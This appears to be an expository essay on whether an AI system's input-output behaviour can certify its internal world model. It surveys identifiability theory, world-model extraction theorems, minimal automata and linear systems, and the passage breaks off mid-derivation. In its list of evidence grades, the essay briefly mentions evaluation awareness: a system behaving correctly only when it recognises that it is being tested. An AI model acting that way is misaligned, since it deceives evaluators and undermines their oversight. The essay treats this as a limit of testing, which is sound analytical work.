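# Can input-output behaviour certify what internal world model an AI system holds?

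## What the question asks and what identifiability means

A world model is information inside a system about how its environment is arranged and how it changes. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to simulate events, so they can try out an action before taking it. Artificial intelligence researchers applied the idea to game-playing programs, robots, video generators and language models, and broadened the term as they did so. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, remarks that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model.

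Most people who test an AI system have black-box access, which means they can supply inputs and record outputs but cannot inspect the weights (the numbers the system acquired in training) or the activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). White-box access lets a tester inspect one or both. The difference matters for safety because a system with a harmless goal can do damage if it has a false picture of its surroundings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone that will leave the pizza in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. A tester who happened to send that drone only to correctly labelled addresses would see every delivery succeed.

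### Environment, behaviour and internals

The environment has states, and taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The system's behaviour consists of the outputs, or output probabilities, it gives for each input or history. If the system acts, its behaviour is its policy π(a | h, g), the probability that it takes action a after history h under goal g. The history is the record of observations and actions so far. A language model's behaviour is the probability it gives each possible next word or word fragment. The internals are the weights and activations that produce those outputs.

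An AI system's internals determine its behaviour, since anyone who holds the weights can run the system. Whether its behaviour determines its internals is a harder question, and it is easily confused with whether behaviour reveals the environment. A passenger who rides with a taxi driver for a year can work out the one-way streets from the driver's turns without learning how the driver remembers them. Similarly, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent approximately determines the transition probabilities of its environment. They state that they aim to recover the true dynamics, and that the model the agent uses to generate its actions is a separate matter.

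### Three kinds of world model

The state representation of a robot that carries parcels around an office building is whatever inside it encodes the current situation, such as which corridor it is in, which parcel it is carrying and whether the lift is open. Its transition model gives the probability of each next situation for each action, for example a 95 per cent chance that driving forward from the lobby ends in front of the lift. Its subjective model is the model it uses to evaluate its options when it picks a route, whether or not that model matches the building.

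The robot can have any of these without the others. An engineer could give it an excellent position sensor and a fixed table that lists a turn for each position and destination. It would then have a state representation, but no transition model, because nothing in it would encode where a turn leads, and no subjective model, because it would not compare options. Now suppose the robot stores how all the corridors connect, and someone switches it off and restarts it in a bare storeroom. Its transition model is intact, but it no longer correctly represents where it is. Or suppose the component that compresses the video feed has learned the correct layout, but the route planner uses an old floor plan that shows a door where there is now a wall. The robot then contains an accurate transition model but acts on a false subjective model.

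Researchers use "world model" in these different senses. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the transition function with bounded error. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, cover only the representation of state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the subjective model. They call any probabilistic statement derived from an AI's internal model a belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that a decision will lead to some event, and they see no reason in principle to expect the internal model to match reality.

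The same division applies to world models that people build deliberately. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) treats a world model as two coupled parts, an encoder that infers the state from observations and a dynamics model that predicts how the state evolves under actions. Evidence can be enough to identify one part but not the other. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) derives separate conditions for recovering the representation and for recovering the transitions.

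A model's uses also depend on its kind. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of models, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will stand relative to one another later on. A simulator can be used to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

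### Identifiability

Let C be a set of candidate internal models, and let E(c) be the evidence that candidate c would produce. The candidates are identifiable when E is one-to-one, meaning that different candidates always produce different evidence. Someone with the evidence could then, in principle, work out which candidate produced it. A single property of the candidates can be identifiable even when the candidates are not, as long as candidates that produce the same evidence never differ in that property.

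Often the evidence determines a model's parameters except for a known set of changes that don't affect the evidence. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. Its output, w₂w₁x, depends only on the product of the weights, so the pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) give the same output for every input. More generally, multiplying one weight by any nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number doesn't change the output. The weights are therefore identifiable up to this rescaling.

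Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the general case of networks with two such layers, with matrices in place of single weights. Without further constraints, the activations between the layers could take almost any form, and they found weights that arranged the activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. When they also required the weights to be as small as possible overall, the activations became unique up to rotation and reflection. Under that requirement, the similarity between the activations for any two inputs is identifiable, because rotation and reflection do not change it.

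The term comes from econometrics. Each recorded price and quantity in a market is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve, and many different pairs of curves can fit the same points. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) credits Philip Wright with first recognising the problem. In 1915, Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) divided inference into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution, and then from that distribution to the equations that describe economic behaviour.

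Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, put the second step in general form. They define a structure as a hidden mechanism that generates a distribution of observed variables. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution, and a structure is identifiable within a stated set if no other structure in the set is equivalent to it. Their analysis assumes the distribution is known exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot make an unidentifiable structure identifiable.

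The answer also depends on which structures the investigator admits as candidates, and a narrow enough set makes anything identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against narrowing the set just to obtain an answer, and insisted that the restrictions come from prior knowledge of the phenomenon. Twenty years later, in *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), Bellman and Åström extended the problem to systems with inputs and outputs. They asked how far one can "get insight into the internal structure of a system from input-output measurements".

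### Two counting machines

Two very small machines show that even perfect evidence of input-output behaviour can leave some doubt about a system's internal world model. Both read a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and after each symbol report whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

Machine A has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state when it reads a 1, stays put when it reads a 0, and reports the name of its state. Machine B has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and counts the 1s modulo 4. It starts in 0, moves up one state when it reads a 1 (from 3 it returns to 0), and stays put when it reads a 0. It reports "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. The two machines run as follows on the string 10111.

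| Symbol read | State of A | State of B | Report of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Even | 0 | even |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | odd |
| 0 | Odd | 1 | odd |
| 1 | Even | 2 | even |
| 1 | Odd | 3 | odd |
| 1 | Even | 0 | even |

The reports agree on every string. At the start, A is in Even and B's state number is even. A 0 changes neither machine's state. A 1 switches A's state and also switches B's number between even and odd, including at the step from 3 back to 0. So the two still match after every symbol.

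Yet B holds information that A lacks. A is in the same state after 11 as after 1111, while B is in state 2 after 11 and state 0 after 1111. Suppose the delivery robot starts out facing north and each 1 stands for a quarter-turn to the right. Then B encodes the robot's compass heading, while A encodes only whether the robot is facing along the north–south axis or the east–west axis.

Systems that give the same outputs on every input in a stated set are behaviourally equivalent on that set. A and B are equivalent on the set of all strings, so an observer cannot tell from outputs which of them is in the box. Some properties of the hidden machine are still identifiable. The report depends on the state, so any machine that gives these reports must be in different states after an even and an odd number of 1s. If the observer also knows that the machine has only two states, its whole design is identifiable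 except for the names of the states. A is the minimal machine for this behaviour, the one with the fewest states.

Under the present reporting rule, B's extra information never affects a report. But if an engineer replaced the rule, B could report the full heading at once, while A would first need more states.

### Grades of behavioural evidence

An observer of A and B could at least imagine having the complete record of their behaviour. Evidence about real systems comes in several grades:

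- The whole input-output function, meaning the exact output or output probabilities for every possible input. Proofs often assume this much. It is within reach for some very small systems, such as the networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so that one picture displays everything the network does. Two such networks can draw the same skull although one represents the symmetry of the face internally and the other handles the two sides through separate, tangled pathways.
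- An approximation to that function. Two systems may give nearly the same probabilities everywhere, and it does not follow that their internals are nearly the same. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations.
- Finitely many tests. A machine that counts correctly for a thousand symbols and then repeats its last report for ever will pass any set of shorter tests. Systems that choose at random add another difficulty, since each trial reveals one sampled action and not the probabilities behind it. Levine lists as an open problem how many such samples a tester would need to recover an agent's causal model of its environment.
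- Tests under changed goals or environments. Levine's example is a thermostat that someone has wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater: it goes on calling for more as the room gets colder. Months of normal operation would not have exposed this.
- Tests the system can recognise. A machine that counted properly only on strings beginning 1111, because its tester always began that way, would have a flawless record. Behaviour that depends on signs of being under test goes by the name of evaluation awareness.

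Observing a system under changed conditions reveals much more than observing it in a single setting. But if we already have the whole input-output function, and its inputs include every history, goal and notice of a change, then changing the conditions adds nothing, because the function already contains the system's response to each of them. Koopmans and Reiersøl made a related distinction in economics. Observed regularities are enough for a forecast that assumes an unchanged economy, but the most relevant problems involve a change in the mechanism and require a separate inquiry into what is identifiable.

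### A definition that refers to the internals

Li and colleagues offer a formal test for whether a network contains a world model, and it does not rest on the network's accuracy. Write W for the world and α for the process, such as a camera, that turns the world into the network's input. The network computes activations Z from the input by a function f₁, and its output from Z by a function f₂. The activations contain a world model M if there are functions φ, from the world to M, and g, from the activations to M, such that

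φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

There are thus two ways to find M, and they must give the same result. In the paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, M is the robot's place on a floor plan. We can find that place by looking at the room, or by feeding the camera's input to the network and reading the place from the activations. The definition treats M as a homomorphic image of the world, a simplified copy that preserves the relevant structure. Both φ and g must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance (g is often linear), because a complex enough g could do all the modelling itself, and every network would then meet the definition.

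Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could recover M from the raw input, and "emergent" if none could recover it from the output. It is "causal" if M determines some varying aspect of what the network does. Li and colleagues illustrate the causal condition with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that unit at one value made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at another made it produce positive text.

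Correct output alone does not meet these conditions. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table, and they think it unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. The counting machines are a clearer example, because their outputs never differ. Let M be the number of 1s modulo 4. B's state gives M directly but its report does not, so B has an emergent world model. A has none, because its state carries exactly the same information as its report.

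Richens and colleagues compute a world model's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone, so under their definition two agents with the same policy have the same world model, whatever their internals. The disagreement over the title question is therefore partly about what "world model" should mean, and partly about what one can prove or measure once that meaning is settled.

### Four positions

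One position is that capable behaviour determines a world model, because if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, the workings of its environment can be derived from its policy. A more cautious position, in the tradition of Koopmans and Reiersøl, is that behaviour determines only a class of equivalent models, not which of them the system holds. A third is that behaviour leaves the inner workings open, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The last draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold brings scarcity. On this view, having a world model means behaving in ways that such a description predicts.

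## The view that capable behaviour fixes a world model

The main support for this view is a theorem by Richens and colleagues, first published in 2025 in *General agents need world models*. It implies that an agent can't become competent enough at varied, many-step tasks without learning a model of how its surroundings work. This applies even to model-free systems, which aren't built around an explicit model for planning but are trained directly towards actions that have worked. The paper's later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what the proof establishes.

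### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay fixed, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other.

The tester states goals in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. The simplest goal is to reach certain situations now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of simple goals, and a composite goal is met by completing any one of several lists. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has two lists, one for each order, with three subgoals each. A goal's depth is the length of its longest list, so this goal has a depth of three.

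In the basic theorem the agent's policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action. The agent's competence has two parameters, the failure rate δ and the maximum depth n. For every composite goal of depth n or less,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best chance any policy could have.

An agent with δ = 0.1 must therefore succeed at least 54 per cent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 60 per cent of the time. The standard is relative, so an agent can meet it and still almost always fail at a goal that even the best policy rarely achieves.

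### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a delivery robot's building has a stiff door, and a tester wants to know the probability P that a push opens it. In the theorem's notation, the state s is standing at the door, the action a is pushing it, and the state s′ is being in the corridor beyond.

1. Choose a number of trials N and a threshold k, and give the robot an either-or goal. It may begin with action a and then make N attempts at the door, of which at most k succeed. Or it may begin with some other action b and then make N attempts, of which more than k succeed.
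2. Ask the policy for the robot's first action. Since the two options have different opening moves, the answer shows which option the robot is pursuing.
3. Raise k, starting from 0, until the first action switches from b to a.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by N. The result is the estimate of P.

The method works because the goal has no deadline. After each attempt the robot can always get back to the door eventually, so the layout of the rest of the building makes no difference to its best chance of success. That chance depends only on P. The probability of exactly r successes is the binomial one, C(N, r) Pʳ(1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to place r successes among N attempts. With P = 0.3 and ten trials, the options compare like this:

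| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | b |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | b |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | b |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | a |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | a |

An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the tester estimates P as 3/10. This estimate is exactly right only by luck, since the robot would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35. More trials would let the tester estimate P more precisely.

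δ limits how early or late an imperfect robot may switch. With δ = 0.1, the robot still has to switch at 3, because at k = 2 the worse option's chance is only 62 per cent of the better one's. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at 2, and the tester would then estimate 0.2.

The tester needs only the robot's first move for each k, so the robot never has to push the door during the test. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

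### How accurate the estimates are

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a limit on the error. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the depth of the goals, not the number of trials. Each trial uses two subgoals (get to the door and push, then end up on the right side of it) and the opening move adds one, so N trials need a depth of 2N + 1. With n = 101, which allows 50 trials, and δ = 0.1, the bound for P = 0.5 is about 0.075, so the estimate lies between 0.425 and 0.575.

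For P = 0.01 the bound is about 0.015, which is smaller but still larger than P itself. An outcome with a 1 per cent chance has a 60 per cent chance of never occurring in 50 trials, so a competent agent will choose "at most none" straight away, and the tester will record a probability of zero. An agent with δ = 0.1 could give that answer for any P up to about 0.015. This is a serious weakness if the rare outcome is harmful, such as the robot falling down the stairs. To reduce the bound to half of P, the tester would need goals about 880 subgoals deep for P = 0.01, and about 89,000 deep for P = 0.0001.

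Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, obtained a tighter bound for goals of moderate depth. They compare "exactly r successes" with "exactly r + 1", and they require competence only on goals that isolate the transition in question. Their error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With the same n and δ, this comes to about 0.037 for P = 0.5 and 0.007 for P = 0.01. But the part that depends on P does not shrink as the goals get deeper, so for P = 0.5 the original bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530.

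### What the experiment found

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the extraction procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five next states. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. The procedure used only each agent's policy.

Every agent failed completely (δ = 1) on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth an agent could handle at a given average failure rate. Good average performance was enough for the procedure to work in this environment, even though the proof assumes good performance on every goal.

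The agents with the longest training had a mean error of 0.066 when the tester used goals of depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. Going beyond depth 100 barely reduced the error, probably because the remaining error was the agents' own. A walk of 10,000 steps tries each action in each state about 100 times, so an agent's estimates are still imperfect, and further testing cannot correct them.

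These agents were also model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates, so it already contained a world model for the procedure to find. The experiment shows that the extraction tolerates broken assumptions, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim, which is about agents that weren't designed to have a world model.

### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

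Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two assumptions from the theorem, one of which was that the agent is deterministic. An agent that randomises may sometimes choose each of the two opening actions, so the tester looks for the value of k at which a becomes more likely than b. This requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin, and does everything else right, succeeds at half its attempts at these either-or goals. That is always at least half the best possible chance, so the agent satisfies δ = 0.5 even though its choices reveal nothing. When δ is below 0.5, the error still shrinks as one over the square root of the depth, but the guarantee is weaker. For 50 trials, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

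The other assumption was that the agent sees which state it is in. The theorem holds without it, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and traces it to the design of the goals. They have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all its attempts at the door, and no strategy has a better chance of the required number of successes. The agent needs knowledge only for its opening choice. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the tester stated the goals in terms of what the agent observes, an agent to which all states look alike could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for slowness.

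His third change makes the goals simpler. "At most three successes in ten" covers 176 different orders of success and failure, each a separate list in the composite goal. Cifuentes needs only two lists at a time, one for r successes in a row and one for s failures in a row. If P = 0.3, the chance of two straight successes is 0.09, of ten straight failures 0.028, and of three straight successes 0.027. An optimal agent therefore chooses two successes over ten failures, but ten failures over three successes. Those two choices show that P is between about 0.245 and 0.302. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original bound guarantees, and the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

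### How much narrower tasks reveal

Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues concerns myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to reach the target, without knowing how likely. If pushing and pulling a door are equally likely to open it, either choice is optimal, whether both work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so the agent's policy places no bounds on the probability. With a longer goal, the agent still only chooses between two options, but the tester can estimate the probability by adjusting k until the agent switches options. Even then, the tester cannot determine some facts, such as which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. That requires testing agents that adapt to changed environments.

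In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to derive a model from much less. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable condition, as a thermostat does with a room. They concluded that it is pointless to try to design a regulator without first building a model.

The proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. Richens and colleagues read it as showing that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, which is little evidence of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

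Virgo and colleagues prove a version that does cover every good regulator, but it relies on an observer's interpretation. An agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of acceptable pairs of agent state x and environment state y that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states y that R pairs with x. They prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that when the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its new belief allows for every environment state that its old belief and the reading leave possible.

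The model may be trivial, as in Virgo and colleagues' example of a doorstop. The doorstop has one state, so the observer attributes to it a single, unchanging belief, roughly that the door is in one of the conditions in which it stays open. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice to begin every design with a model. Under their theorem, the model also depends partly on the observer's interpretation. The extraction procedure, by contrast, produces numbers that one can compare with the real door.

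An agent that does one thing as well as possible falls between the doorstop and the general agent. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They consider a deterministic, memoryless policy that maximises some reward over states, and an observer who initially considers all possible environments equally likely. With m actions and S states, there are m^S deterministic, memoryless policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of the environments, because relabelling the actions turns the environments where one policy is best into those where another is best. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is optimal therefore shrinks the range of possible environments by a factor of m^S, which gives the observer exactly S log₂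 m bits of information.

For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The result holds for almost any reward. It even covers an agent that maximises only its next reward, provided it might start in any state. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because knowing that a myopic agent pushes the door makes some environments less likely but doesn't rule out any particular value of P.

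Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the original theorem feel unnatural. Few people will ask a robot to get through a door at most three times out of ten, for example. Richens and colleagues regard temporal logic as the natural language for instructions and safety constraints, and point to agents that already follow new goals written in it without further training. This is a better defence of temporal logic than of these particular goals, because an agent could excel at every task people give it and still answer the either-or questions badly.

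### The real door and the robot's idea of it

Suppose now that someone has oiled the door, so that it opens 70 per cent of the time, but the robot still plans as if it opens 30 per cent of the time. Its choice switches at k = 3, and the tester again records 0.3. That figure describes the probability the robot acts on, but it is wrong for the door. This does not contradict the theorem, because the robot no longer meets the theorem's conditions. At k = 3 it chooses at most three successes, which now has a chance of about 0.01, over an alternative with a chance of 0.99.

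In general, the procedure recovers the real dynamics if the agent is competent in the real environment. Recovering the agent's subjective model requires a different assumption, which Richens and colleagues state explicitly. They assume that the agent comes within δ of the best policy when performance is calculated with the probabilities in its own model instead of the true ones. The same proof then shows that the procedure recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. They note that this assumes less about the agent than Savage's theorem, the classic derivation of beliefs from preferences.

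The assumption is still substantial because it takes for granted that the agent has a subjective model and nearly always acts on it. The result can therefore show what the model contains, but it cannot be evidence that the model exists. A tester who knows neither the door nor the robot also cannot tell how to interpret an answer of 0.3. It might come from a competent robot and a stiff door, from a mistaken robot and an oiled door, or from a robot that has the right figure but plans badly with it. Richens and colleagues accept that poor planning can hide knowledge this way, and that probing the activations might find what their method misses.

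### Information that the agent need not use

A robot could be optimal at every goal that the extraction uses without having a map or being able to plan. Its designer, who knows the building well, could give it a table of the right opening action for every transition and every k. After the opening action, the robot would move at random until it reached the door, push, and then move at random again. Cifuentes showed that random movement is good enough for these goals. A tester could therefore recover the whole transition function from the robot's answers. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 trials, the table would have about 100,000 yes-or-no entries and take up about 13 kilobytes.

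This robot encodes the transition probabilities in the places where its entries switch from b to a. But it never uses them to predict what a push will do or to choose a route, and it has no component that could do either. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy. It does not prove that the agent plans with the model, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

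They also argue that the activations of a capable agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. But the activations for one goal have to determine only one action, which reveals very little about P. The estimate comes from comparing the agent's actions across many goals. The system as a whole, including its weights, must hold the information, but it may be scattered there in pieces that the system never combines.

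One could reply that no real agent works from a table. The theorem defines competence over all composite goals up to depth n, and by Cifuentes's count the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n. No physical table could list them, so an agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to use world models. But it is an argument about storage and not part of the proof, which needs only the small set of goals that fits in the table.

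### Checking that the agent is competent

The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible policy. For the door goals, the best possible chance of success depends on P, the number the tester is trying to find, so the tester cannot work out the failure rate just by recording how often the robot succeeds. A robot that achieves the ten-trial goal with k = 2 about 62 per cent of the time is optimal if the door opens 30 per cent of the time. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the best possible rate is 99.8 per cent and the robot is doing badly.

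Lu and colleagues make this dependence explicit. Their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, and certifies a transition only if that value is consistent with the agent's choices. They point out that the estimate comes from behaviour alone and only the check needs the true value, which they suggest getting from a simulator or logged data. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When the task depended on transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. A test of this kind can be used to find the parts of a known environment that an agent handles well, but not to discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

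Richens and colleagues answer that competence can be measured, so it is a better starting point than assuming that agents have world models. They also draw a conclusion from the theorem that requires no measurement. If every sufficiently general agent encodes its environment's dynamics, then training one is at least as hard as learning those dynamics, and where the dynamics are too complex to learn, no such agent is possible. This argument is sound within its scope. They also hope that safety researchers will extract models from capable agents and use them to verify the agents' plans. This proposal faces the earlier difficulty, because the people who most need the extracted model have no independent knowledge of the environment.

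The required competence is also hard for an agent to achieve. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any δ below 1, a deterministic agent that ignores its history and is less than optimal falls short on some goal, possibly a very deep one. They also show that when an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would meet the standard on all of them. For example, the robot that plans on a 30 per cent chance chooses poorly in the building with the oiled door, but the same policy would be excellent in a building where the door is still stiff.

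## The view that behaviour fixes only a class of equivalent models

For several families of system, from simple automata to language models, mathematicians have proved that a system's whole input-output function identifies its internal design up to certain changes, such as renaming the states or rotating the coordinates. To use such a theorem, a tester has to know from some other source that the system belongs to the relevant family.

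### Finite machines

For example, a machine might read a binary number one digit at a time and report after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by three. Two input histories are equivalent if the machine's reports agree now and after every possible continuation. The histories 1 and 100 (one and four) are equivalent because both leave a remainder of 1, and reading a digit d always turns a remainder r into the remainder of 2r + d. The histories 1 and 10 are not equivalent, because a further 1 turns them into 11 (three) and 101 (five), and only three is divisible by three. All histories fall into three classes, one for each remainder.

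John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a machine with finitely many states can produce a behaviour consisting of yes-or-no reports if and only if this sorting puts the histories into finitely many classes. The minimal machine has one state for each class and is unique except for the names of its states.

If two histories bring a machine to the same state, it will respond identically to every continuation of them, so the histories must be equivalent. A machine therefore needs at least one state per class of equivalent histories. If it has exactly one state per class, the classes also determine its transitions, because adding the same digit to equivalent histories produces equivalent histories.

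One can also start from a larger machine and merge its states. The following machine stores a number's remainder after division by six, but outputs only whether the number is divisible by three.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | no |

States 0 and 3 have the same report and the same next states, so no continuation distinguishes them. The same is true of 1 and 4, and of 2 and 5. Merging each pair gives the three-state machine. The larger machine also recorded whether the number was even, and merging discards that information because no report depends on it.

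The theorem covers only deterministic machines, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Nondeterministic machines can follow several transitions at once, and two quite different ones with the same behaviour can both have the fewest possible states.

### Linear systems

In many engineering models the state is a list of numbers that changes by a linear rule:

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

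Here x is the present state, x′ the next state, u the input and y the output, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. For any invertible matrix T, a system with state Tx and matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ gives the same outputs. Rudolf Kalman showed in the 1960s that if two linear models respond identically to every input from a zero starting state, and both are minimal, meaning that they use as few state variables as possible, then some change of coordinates T turns one into the other.

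A trolley runs on a rail, with a motor that changes its speed by u each second and an output that gives its position. One model stores the position p and the speed v, and updates them to p + v and v + u. Another stores the present position a and the position b that the trolley will reach in one second, and updates them to b and 2b − a + u. The two models always give the same output. The second has no variable for speed, but anyone inspecting it could compute the speed as b − a. The outputs show that a minimal model has two state variables and that speed is a linear function of them, but not whether speed is stored as its own variable.

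### Random processes

When outputs are random, the natural extension is to merge histories that give the same probabilities for the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the resulting classes causal states. These states and the transition probabilities between them make up the minimal predictive machine, or ε-machine.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict the future as well as the whole history does. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, apart from histories with zero probability. If it also stores no more information than they do, it is the same grouping with different labels. These results are about predicting futures of every length. A system that only has to predict the next ten symbols could merge two histories whose predictions first differ at the eleventh.

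Predicting a process can take far more memory than producing it. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, give the example of a source that prints runs of 1s broken by single 0s. It has two hidden states, here called Waiting and Ready. In Waiting, it always prints a 1, then either stays or moves to Ready. In Ready, it either prints another 1 and stays, or prints a 0 and returns to Waiting. Here, a fair coin toss decides each choice.

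An observer who sees a 0 knows that the source is now in Waiting. After n consecutive 1s, the probability that it is in Ready is n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of that. This second probability is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it rises with each further 1, approaching 1/2. A perfect predictor therefore has to count the 1s since the last 0, which takes infinitely many states.

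Travers and Crutchfield show that the minimal machine is unique if the state and the next symbol determine the next state, and if no two states give the same future probabilities. Both conditions are needed. The two-state source breaks the first, since after it prints a 1 in Waiting it may be in either state. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* notes that machines that break the first condition can be much smaller than the minimal predictive machine, and that nobody had found a standard one among them by 2011. A language model meets the first condition because its activations are a function of the text so far, so anyone who knows the text and the weights can work out the model's state.

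Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, extend the theory to processes that respond to actions, such as the simulated environments that engineers use to test AI agents before release. An agent cannot distinguish two simulations that return the same outcomes with the same probabilities for every sequence of actions, so a simulator for a simple robot can leave out the quantum physics of the planet. They call a model of the environment predictive if its state holds no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. They prove that merging equivalent states reduces every predictive model of the environment to the same minimal machine. If one perfect predictor represented a room as particles and another represented it as furniture, merging would reduce both to the same machine.

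The proof does not extend to models that are not predictive, such as the two-state source, whose hidden state holds information about the next symbol that no observer could get from past symbols. Merging can leave redundant states in these models, because it combines only states that give identical probabilities for future symbols, and a state is also redundant if its probabilities are a weighted combination of other states' probabilities. Rosas and colleagues remove this redundancy with a linear transformation. The reduced machine gives the right output probabilities, but it may assign negative "probabilities" to its states, in which case nobody can run it as a sequence of events.

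### Predictors with a softmax output

The final step of a typical language model has a simple enough form to allow a similar theorem. The model turns the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers f(x), called the embedding. It also has a list of M numbers g(y), the unembedding, for each token y (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results, which gives the inner product f(x)·g(y). The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities:

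p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Now choose a reference token y₀ and compare the other tokens with it. The sum cancels, and the log-odds are

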